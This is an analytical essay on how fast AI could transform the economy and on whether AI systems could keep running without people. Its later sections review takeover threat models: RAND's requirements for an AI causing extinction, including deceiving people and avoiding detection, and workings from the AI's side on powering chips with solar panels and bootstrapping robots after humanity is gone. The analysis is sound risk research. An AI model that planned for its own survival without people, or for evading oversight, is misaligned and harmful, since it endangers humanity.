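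According to Forethought, the last doubling of the world's robots took six years. The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and expects yearly installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. Even if no robot wore out, the total would reach only about 7.9 million by the end of 2029. These figures don't directly test Forethought's estimate, because most of these robots are arms that repeat a fixed motion, and factories buy only as many as they can use. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was strong. So a doubling time of a year or two seems possible once robots can do nearly all the physical work and their owners reinvest nearly everything. If consumption stays at ordinary levels, or a few tasks still require people, several years is more realistic.

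### What robots can do

Carmakers such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz have tested humanoid robots in their factories on jobs such as carrying and loading parts. A robot that usually succeeds at such a job can still need a lot of human help. Suppose it makes 60 attempts an hour, 96% of them succeed, and a person takes five minutes to sort out each failure. The robot then needs 12 minutes of help an hour, so one person can look after five robots. At 99.6% success, one person could look after 50. The history of self-driving cars suggests that getting from 96% to 99.6% may take longer than reaching 96%. But even robots that succeed 96% of the time would raise output per worker considerably if they were fast enough.

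Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, doubts that humanoid robots will soon have skilled hands. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that companies are trying to teach robots from videos of people at work, but video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He describes an experiment in which a person took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and about four times as long once her fingertips were numb. He adds that AI learned speech and images only after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record and process them, and that nobody has done this for touch.

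Some evidence suggests that sight can replace much of touch. For two decades, surgeons operated through da Vinci robots that gave them almost no sense of force. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding laundry using only cameras and the positions of its own joints. But surgeons know from experience how tissue feels, and small mistakes matter little when folding laundry. Robot makers seem to take the lack of touch seriously, since Figure AI put touch sensors in the fingertips of the humanoid it introduced in October 2025. More robots at work would also generate the touch data that Brooks says is missing.

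His argument applies more to old factories than to new ones. Engineers can design new parts that a simple gripper can hold, and Forethought expects most machines in the loop to eventually stop resembling people. Brooks also predicts that successful "humanoids" will have wheels and specialised hands. A thirty-year-old substation is harder for machines to repair, because its designers assumed that a person would reach in and find the bolt by touch. The loop will depend on such equipment until it has built replacements.

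## How bottlenecks enter forecasts of AI takeoff

Forecasts of takeoff often merge three speeds: how fast AI gains abilities, how fast industry can build chips, power stations and robots, and how fast GDP grows. Bottlenecks affect these speeds differently. For example, an old substation that only people can repair delays the building of robots, but it doesn't stop AI from getting better at mathematics.

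AI's abilities have grown faster than the AI industry or the wider economy. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, the best AI score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The industry is also growing quickly, but its construction plans span years. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American data centres with a capacity of 183 gigawatts will be complete by 2032, and that the spending will average 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railways or the highways took. American GDP has been growing at about 2.4% a year.

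A forecaster can consistently expect AI ability to improve quickly while GDP grows slowly. Suppose AI makes all cognitive work free within 15 years. At σ = 0.3, the ceiling formula allows total output to rise by at most 19% if nobody changes jobs, which adds about 1.2 percentage points a year. Annual growth would rise from 2% to a little over 3%, even if AI ability exceeded what every scale can measure. Industry can also grow faster than GDP, because the production loop is a small part of what people buy.

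"Fast takeoff" can refer to rapid gains in AI ability or to rapid economic growth. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, forecasts ability, with AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence in a single year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a July update put it closer to 75%. Someone could accept these estimates and still expect GDP growth of 3% in 2030.

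### One formula, two answers

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, published the best-known low forecast that year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied a few numbers:

1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would save 27% of labour costs on them. Labour is 57% of the total cost, so the whole saving is 15.4%.
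4. 4.6% × 15.4% = 0.71% higher productivity after ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu within months. They used the same formula with different inputs, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Their middle estimate was about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. Smaller differences in several inputs can produce a gap that large because the formula multiplies them. For example, if three times as many tasks are exposed, twice the fraction is worth automating, and the savings are 50% larger, the result is nine times as big.

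σ has little effect on either forecast. With Acemoglu's inputs, the production function from the ceiling calculation gives a gain of 0.64% at σ = 0.3, 0.71% at 0.5 and 0.77% at 1. Bottlenecks limit large improvements much more than small ones, and a 15% saving is small. The forecast is low because AI affects only 4.6% of tasks. Even if AI did those tasks at no cost, output would rise by only 4.8% at σ = 0.5.

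Acemoglu kept that share low partly because he distinguished easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones that depend on context. The mathematics results of 2026 fit this distinction well, since anyone with the right software can check a proof. Medicine fits it less well, because diagnosis is a standard example of a hard task and Microsoft's system beat physicians at it in simulated cases. The 4.6%, which was supposed to cover a decade, also looks dated. Todd reports that people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%, though this doesn't measure quite the same thing as Acemoglu's figure.

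### From Davidson's report to GATE

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy assumed AI that could replace people at every task. More output then pays for more AI workers, which produce more ideas, and those ideas raise output again. No human bottleneck remains in that loop, and growth could reach 30% a year this century. Davidson also noted that growth had already risen about tenfold with the Industrial Revolution, from 0.3% to 3% a year.

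Benjamin Jones, the economist who later calculated how much AI could speed up research, reviewed the report and thought the number implausible. He objected, as quoted in Understanding AI, that the better technologies get, "the more we are left struggling with what those technologies don't do." Davidson conceded that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth, but argued that a period of explosive growth could come first. That left them disagreeing mostly about how many tasks AI would take over before the slowdown, and how quickly.

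Epoch AI tried to model exactly that in *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy that anyone can run with their own assumptions. It works as a loop:

1. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips and data centres, and research on better chips and software. Expanding anything quickly costs extra.
2. Chips and better software add up to "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.
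3. Computation spent on training AI raises the automated share, *f*. Computation spent on running it increases the number of digital workers at each automated task.
4. The people whose tasks AI takes over either move smoothly to other tasks or leave work for good, depending on the setting.
5. Human and digital work combine with capital to make output, and the planner invests part of it in the next round.

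Tasks are complements in Epoch AI's model, and its default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.61, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that economic growth in the default run can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated between 50% and 70%.

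Automating a third of the tasks produces so much growth mainly because it happens quickly, and its speed depends on how much the planner invests. By the earlier formula, automating 30% of tasks at σ = 0.61 multiplies output by at most 2.5, if all workers move to the remaining tasks. That is less than 2% growth a year if spread over fifty years, but 20% a year over five. At σ = 0.3, output rises at most 1.7-fold, which is still 11% a year over five years.

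The model's near-term figures look unrealistic. It put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. That is about sixty times the little over $400 billion that the five largest American spenders put into all their capital projects that year, by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. Potlogea and Ho themselves call the model's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

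Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors think there is an even chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never find other work. With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and still becomes explosive near full automation. Investment falls only to about 15% of world output, still far above what real investors have put in. Potlogea and Ho take this gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That seems to trust the model too much, because an error in its level of investment directly affects the pace of automation, and therefore growth.

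GATE also has no separate category for physical work. In the model, enough computation eventually automates any task, even if nobody has built a robot that can do it, so the model omits most of the production loop. It also omits slow adoption by firms and shortages of training data. These omissions tend to make its forecasts of growth faster, but others tend to make them slower. The model leaves out technological progress outside AI, and some AI researchers complain that it doesn't allow for software improving itself without more chips.

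### Expecting brilliant AI and 4% growth

Many economists now expect both extraordinary AI and moderate growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before naming any growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time would take growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6%.

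In their view, double-digit growth needs five things at once. First, automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. Second, people must keep spending heavily on what gets automated. Third, somebody must buy the output and firms must invest to produce it. Fourth, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. Fifth, AI must automate research so that technology advances explosively.

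The last of these isn't strictly necessary, because automating 95% of tasks within ten years could produce explosive growth without further inventions. The second, the bottleneck argument, matters most.

Moll and Imas have also bet that American output per person won't grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against 15% growth, which means that someone betting on it breaks even if its probability is 20%. Moll and Imas would still win the bet if output per person grew by 12% a year for a decade, even though such growth would prove their argument wrong.

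Charles Jones, whose weak-link models give slow growth for decades in one case, also cowrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI developer Anthropic's research institute. The paper uses one model for both its extreme and modest scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. If cognitive work is a third of GDP, then half of it is a sixth of GDP, and at σ = 0.5 the ceiling formula allows GDP to rise by 20% if nobody changes jobs or 44% if everyone does. Growth of 15% a year would reach that ceiling in one to three years unless automation kept spreading or AI also sped up innovation.

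The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (highly accurate forecasters) and 401 members of the public about the American economy. One question was about a scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory. The table gives each group's median forecast.

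| Average yearly GDP growth | Overall forecast, 2045–49 | If AI progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If AI progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

In the economists' rapid case, growth of about 3.4% instead of 2% for 25 years leaves output about 40% higher. At σ = 0.3, with free movement of workers and unlimited machine work, automating only about a fifth of the remaining tasks would produce the same gain. Yet under the scenario's assumptions, AI can already do most tasks as cheaply and reliably as a person, so technical bottlenecks can't explain why so few would be automated. The economists must be expecting law, habit, scarce equipment or customers' tastes to hold back nearly everything else until 2050. They may be right, but that is a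 much stronger claim than doubting AI's capabilities. They were also unsure of their forecast, giving a one-in-ten chance to growth above 7%.

Karger and colleagues found that most disagreement about long-run growth concerned what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If they had given it 50%, and expected 2.4% growth if it did not happen, their average forecast would have risen by only about 0.4 percentage points.

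Two newer surveys roughly agree. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that about 80% of each group surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026. 冷眸's *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (2026) reports on a *Financial Times* survey that asked 94 economists which countries would gain. In that survey, 54% expected significant gains within ten years in many or nearly all of the G20 economies. "Significant" could mean half a percentage point, so that result fits almost every forecast here except Acemoglu's.

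| Forecast | Date | Assumption about complements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2021 | AI can do every task, so no human bottleneck is left | 30% growth a year possible this century |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | σ hardly matters; AI cheapens 4.6% of tasks | 0.07 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Same formula, with more tasks and larger savings | About 0.7 points a year |
| *GATE* | 2025 | σ about 0.61, but computation can automate any task | Over 20% a year at 30% automation |
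| Economists in Karger and colleagues | 2026 | None stated | 3.5% a year by 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
| Moll and Imas | 2026 | Spending shifts to whatever AI doesn't automate | 4–5% a year as a baseline |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2026 | AI automates cognitive work only, at three speeds | From under half a point extra to 15% a year by 2030 |

### Clancy and Besiroglu's exchange

The 2023 debate between Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu is still one of the best exchanges between the two sides. Both suppose that AI can do most or all of what people do, but they disagree about what would follow.

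Besiroglu argues that doubling the workers and machines in an economy more than doubles output, because the extra workers also make discoveries, which any number of people can use. Human populations grow by a few per cent a year at most, which has kept this feedback weak, but AI workers could multiply much faster. Clancy accepts that such a loop is possible but replies that machines have been taking over parts of research for a long time. As long as they take over 1% of research tasks each year and every remaining task gets 1% harder, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%.

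Besiroglu answers that enough digital workers can get around a bottleneck. With 75% of tasks automated, having ten times as many digital workers might raise output as much as doubling all human work, and that increase is easy when the workers are programs. Clancy replies that growth did not change when cranes and industrial robots automated work on docks and assembly lines, even though firms could have built as many of these machines as they liked and the displaced workers did move to other jobs.

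Besiroglu says that earlier automation depended on engineers designing each machine, whereas more computation can make AI better at many tasks at once. The computation used to train AI had been doubling every six months, increasing 100-million-fold in a decade. Doubling every six months for ten years gives only a million-fold increase, so one of the two figures is wrong. Clancy says the increase in computation had not yet affected economic growth.

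Both sides agree that explosive growth probably requires automation either to speed up or to become complete. Clancy doubts that either will happen, because of what he calls "a billion little bottlenecks". For example, crops take a season to grow, and people have limited time to watch films. A robot may have to learn some jobs as slowly as an apprentice does, because the job produces data only at that pace. In lawsuits and advertising, each side would use much of its extra intelligence to counter the other's.

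Besiroglu argues that a company short of time can test a hundred rocket designs at once, which is wasteful but quick, and can replace some tests with simulation. In his view, a raw material limits growth only if it is vital, has no substitute even with advanced technology, and can't be supplied in ten times the quantity. He expects people to repeal or evade regulation because the gains from AI would be so large. Training would also be hard to police, because the cost of training a given system was falling by about 60% a year. He adds, without enthusiasm, that AI might also weaken the voters who want such rules.

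Clancy answers that the case for slower growth doesn't depend on any single bottleneck, because different ones would slow different sectors, and the output of sectors that escaped would become cheap and account for little of the economy. He also points out that the argument about regulation is circular, because it assumes AI is already powerful enough to overcome the rules, when the rules are one of the things that might keep it from becoming that powerful.

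Some of the remaining disagreement is about how many tasks AI will be unable to do, how quickly it can take over the rest, and whether experiments can run side by side. These are factual questions that evidence will settle in time. Evidence on the pace of AI progress has favoured Besiroglu since 2023, but most of Clancy's bottlenecks have not had a real test.

The rest of their disagreement is about method. Clancy doesn't trust a growth model to forecast a world so different from the one it was built to explain, and gives more weight to a century of steady growth. Besiroglu thinks the models and earlier accelerations in growth deserve weight until somebody finds a devastating objection. Clancy applies the same doubt to AI. If reasoning can't establish much without data, then a machine that reasons superbly may also achieve less than people expect. AI's recent successes in mathematics don't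 refute his argument, because mathematics is the field where reasoning needs the least data.

Besiroglu concluded that any probability from 25% to 75% was a fair balance of the evidence. Clancy's estimate of 10–20% is below that range. The two agreed to meet again when income per person has tripled, which would take 55 years at 2% annual growth and six years at 20%.

### The record up to late 2026

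Nearly everyone underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

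OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. They forecast $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by July. But Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) estimates how much the boom has raised American GDP by running the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without it. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to American GDP. The rest raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices, which makes people spend more, the figure is 0.6%.

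His calculation a year earlier, reported by Fortune (2025), sounds very different. In the first half of 2025, investment in computing equipment and software was 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth. Furman warned at the time that growth wouldn't have been near zero without the boom, since lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other sectors. The 92% is the share of growth that came from this investment, whereas the 0.3% is an estimate of how much would be missing without the data centres.

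Neither figure measures what AI does once the data centres are running. Furman left productivity out of the simulation, and calls the signs of a gain so far "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find a small effect in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, and think the recent rise in productivity growth is mostly due to causes that predate generative AI.

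The AI boom hasn't yet sped up American industry in general. Furman finds that private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and that spending on building factories dropped 22% in a year. Much of the growth in industrial capacity is in the countries that make the chips.

### Bottleneck, lag or mismeasurement

AI ability has risen sharply, but GDP has barely moved. A strong bottleneck would produce this pattern, because AI's cognitive work adds little to output while other work stays slow. An ordinary lag would also produce it. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Firms that do adopt it may even look less productive at first, because staff spend time reorganising work instead of producing things to sell. Economists call this the J-curve, and according to the headline of Ma's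 report, the economy is already moving into its "harvest phase".

AI may already be producing gains that the statistics miss. Import AI, a newsletter, describes an estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. This growth was almost invisible because the price of each unit fell so fast. The estimate is weaker evidence of missed gains than it seems, because a strong bottleneck would produce the same figure. If σ (the elasticity of substitution) is low, 27 times as much AI output is worth only a little more to its buyers. Businesses also buy much of that output to make other things, and GDP counts the final product.

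The productivity boom may also be missing because AI revenue is still small relative to the economy. Annual revenue of $100 billion equals about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. Even if customers gained three times what they paid, the benefit would be under 1% of GDP, built up over several years, and ordinary fluctuations in growth can easily hide that. The missing boom is therefore poor evidence for any of the explanations so far, though it will become better evidence as revenue grows.

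AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that Acemoglu is right about hard tasks if copywriters' wages fall while nurses' and electricians' wages don't. But this would also happen during a lag if AI reached copywriting first. The article's other tests are better: whether AI use spreads in regulated sectors such as health care, and whether research output starts to grow with spending on computation instead of with the number of researchers.

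The clearest differences should appear among firms that have already used AI heavily for years.

| What to observe | Strong bottleneck | Ordinary lag | Mismeasurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the heaviest, earliest users | Rises, then levels off | Keeps rising as they reorganise | Rises more in quality than in recorded sales |
| Relative price of work AI can't do | Climbs as adoption spreads | Moves little until adoption spreads | Climbs less once statisticians adjust for quality |
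| Productivity after most firms use AI heavily | Stays near its old trend | Rises well above it | Stays near trend officially, but not in direct measures such as recovery times |

Productivity here has to mean total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined. As RAND points out, output per worker can rise just because firms bought more machinery, and they have bought a great deal. The measure also needs to be adjusted for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment. CSIS finds that the measured boom in output per hour, about 2.5% a year, disappears after this adjustment.

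Programmers are the best early users of AI to watch. Their gains were smaller in finished releases than in code, which looks like a bottleneck. The gains then grew when agents took over some of the later steps, which looks more like a lag. Both can be true of the same firm in different years. Telling them apart would require following the same firms long enough to see whether each new bottleneck takes more or less time to remove than the one before.

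## Whether AI systems could keep running without people

If capable software arrives ten years before capable robots, the economy loses some growth. The same delay would be a more serious problem for an AI that wanted to get rid of people, because people run the power stations and make the chips it needs. If it killed everyone before it could do that work itself, it would stop running. *L'IA dépendante de l'humanité pour sa survie ?* (Adrien, 2026) compares AI to an astronaut, who lives only as long as the equipment keeps supplying air and water.

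The research group AI Impacts made this argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that if everyone died that way, the AI would probably lose too.

Without people, AI systems would lose electricity first. Coal and gas plants need constant deliveries of fuel, and parts of the grid keep breaking, which people repair using spare parts made by other people. The chips would last longer, five to seven years according to AI Impacts, before the AI needed new ones. New chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, in which a few companies dominate each step and engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads.

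A commenter on the post objects that it never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so overlooks obvious partial solutions such as solar power. A high-end AI chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts. In a sunny place, panels produce about a fifth of their rated power on average, so 7 kilowatts of panels, about one large rooftop, could run one chip if batteries covered the nights. The panels last 25 years or more. The AI could also use spare chips. If each chip lasted six years, keeping 100,000 running for a century would take about 1.7 million, and Nvidia alone sells millions of AI chips a year. But the AI would need working robots from the first day to rewire the panels and swap the chips, and a way to repair those robots.

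AI Impacts considers several other objections. An AI might learn to run the whole supply chain by itself, but it couldn't be sure without trying, and an AI with long-term goals would be risking its future on untested skills. It could test them first, but people would notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could persuade or force skilled people to help, but it would need a great many of them, in many countries. Finally, it might not care about surviving. AI Impacts accepts this possibility, but thinks an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to kill everyone.

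The point about testing is the weakest of these, because companies have good commercial reasons to hand chip factories and power grids over to AI. If they do, they will test the AI's skills themselves, at their own expense, and nobody will find it suspicious.

### RAND's extinction study

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, describes a 2025 study of the same problem that he did with an engineer and a mathematician. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

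The team looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate warming of the climate. In every case, an AI would need four things:

1. the goal of causing extinction,
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat,
3. the ability to keep running without human maintainers,
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. They couldn't rule out extinction through disease, and they thought extreme warming could cause it in principle, though AI's role was unclear. Vermeer concludes that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible, and that it couldn't happen by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's reason for the third requirement, which is that after enough deaths, the infrastructure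 AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" while isolated communities were still alive.

To wipe out humanity, an AI would have to keep itself running only until the last survivors were dead. It might do that with solar panels and spare chips, even if it couldn't make new chips. An AI with long-term goals would need much more to keep running.

Critics of the study reply that an AI already in control could spend decades building its own power stations and chip factories, and by then almost any method of killing people would work. This seems right, because RAND's requirements are for an attack on a world that people still run, so they are of little use for predicting what happens after people lose control. Dependence on human labour would delay extinction in that case, but the delay helps only if people can use it to regain control.

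### What self-sufficiency requires

How long the delay might last depends on when AI becomes self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone in January 2026 because people kept arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and industry, that could make more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died.

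Just to keep running without people, a population of AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace its power supply, buildings and chips. To grow, it could at first make its software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. After that, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over centuries, it would also have to find new raw materials, cope with the heat and pollution from its factories, and protect itself against dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what people now know.

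The word "indefinitely" makes this a strict requirement. An AI that ran for a hundred years on spare chips would not meet it, even though it could outlive humanity.

Running without people would also be easier than it seems, because the AI would need only the production loop and not the whole economy. With no people left, that loop could shrink, since most steel, cement and electricity now go into things that people use.

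Cotra's milestone depends on both what AI can do and what companies have built. If people still maintain the power stations by hand, an AI that could do the work with robots may not get the robots in time. She expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated, its companies like new technology, and it can take over the work of slow suppliers. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

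A couple of years seems too short to automate the physical parts of the loop, given the long waits for gas turbines and the time it takes to build chip factories. Cotra answers that earlier AI systems will already have automated much of the loop by then, so the last step will only be an upgrade. That is plausible for a new data centre, but less so for a thirty-year-old substation.

### Ten years or fifty

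In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has a median estimate of 50 years and gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Much of Lee's case comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, since no breakthrough was missing. He suspects a mixture of reliability, repairs, the human labour the robots still need, and thin profits. Waymo has working driverless cars but will still need years to replace most taxis.

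Lee thinks the world would need between 100 million and a billion humanoid robots, and that reaching that number would take 10 to 20 years from the first prototype with all the necessary abilities. Cotra notes that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, about the pace Forethought thinks possible for robots once AI directs the work, factories would have made 10 million robots after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13. Cotra's date is therefore feasible if 10 million robots are enough and today's designs are nearly good enough.

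They disagree about the second condition. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI would quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands are far better at handling objects, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot wouldn't be worth buying if it had to go back to the factory every week to fix a worn-out elbow motor.

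Reliability matters even to an AI that doesn't care about profit. Suppose a robot works around the clock for a week before it breaks, and fixing it, including making the new part, takes 40 hours of robot work. Repairs then use up about a quarter of all robot labour. If each repair took 168 hours, a full week, the robots could do nothing else.

Lee's other main argument is that physical work is scattered. People climb poles to replace cables, crawl under buildings and clear faults in remote mines. Even if a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee thinks it would more likely take tens of millions of people, though he is unsure of the number.

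Simple arithmetic supports Lee's view for the near future. Roughly 800 million people work in industry worldwide, and 1% of that is 8 million. Reducing the number to 8,000 would require something like an industrial base a twentieth of today's size, with machines doing 99.98% of the work.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of the physical tasks that still require people. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess with separate programs, but AI systems learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time, by training on a very broad range of text. She thinks robots will likewise learn the remaining physical tasks at about the same time, through broad training.

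Lee replies that a specialised machine bolted to the floor, with a person to carry boxes to it, is usually cheaper than a humanoid robot, so companies would automate 95–99% of a job and hire someone for the rest. This is his best argument, because it would hold even if robots could do everything. But it gets weaker as the economy grows. If machines did 99% of the work and output rose a hundredfold, the last 1% would need as many people as the whole job does now. Their wages would rise, which would give companies more reason to replace them.

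Robots may not be the only way for AI systems to keep running without people. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work to produce tiny, self-copying machines that are partly biological, which would make most of today's industry unnecessary. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades to develop. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that almost nobody has worked out how hard such technologies are to build. Researchers have thought a great deal about how capable AI might become, but they rarely pick one technology, state what the AI can do, and estimate how long the work would take, so any confident date for these technologies, early or late, is a guess.

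### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine working. Economists call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but can't easily put into words.

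*The Silicon Leash*, a blog post by dnhkng, gives the example of TSMC and its rival Samsung, which buy the same printing machines and have similar research budgets. In the 3-nanometre generation of chips, about 90% of TSMC's chips work, against about 50% of Samsung's. TSMC gave engineers for its Arizona plant 12 to 18 months of training in Taiwan. The post concludes that even a superintelligent AI would depend on human chip makers for at least 10 to 20 years.

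The example supports a weaker conclusion. A factory with Samsung's results needs 1.8 times as many wafers to make the same number of working chips. That can ruin a company competing with TSMC, but it wouldn't matter much to an AI with no competitors. However, Samsung has decades of its own experience, and a beginner with no teachers might at first produce no working chips.

One of Cotra's two replies to Lee is that companies will already have trained AI systems on this work because it pays. Lee isn't sure it does, since replacing a few thousand employees saves only their salaries unless a shortage of people limits production. Cotra answers that TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects, and Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, adds that American plants lack people with the right training. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that they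 lack the expertise that is hard to write down, which would make that expertise both the most valuable thing to automate and the hardest.

She also replies that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error, which is how people originally acquired the knowledge. But a wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced factory, so ten rounds, each building on the last, would take two and a half years however fast the AI thinks.

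Some of the skills that would be missing without people are manual. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* estimates that AI could do engineers' work 100 to 1,000 times faster, but notes that chip factories are also short of technicians to repair and maintain equipment. AI could train more technicians quickly, but only if there were people to train. According to CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, data centres also need electricians, pipefitters and welders to wire, cool and commission them.

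### How simple the supply chain could be

Companies designed today's chip supply chain to make chips cheaply in huge numbers. An AI supplying only itself could choose simpler methods that no business would pay for.

Some people who study AI risk think AI systems could keep running without people even from a very small start. Suppose everyone is dead, and one AI as clever as a great scientist runs on a solar-powered chip and remotely controls two robots. With nobody to interrupt them, the robots collect more chips and solar panels from empty buildings, and each chip and panel runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap. Eventually there are enough copies and robots to start making chips.

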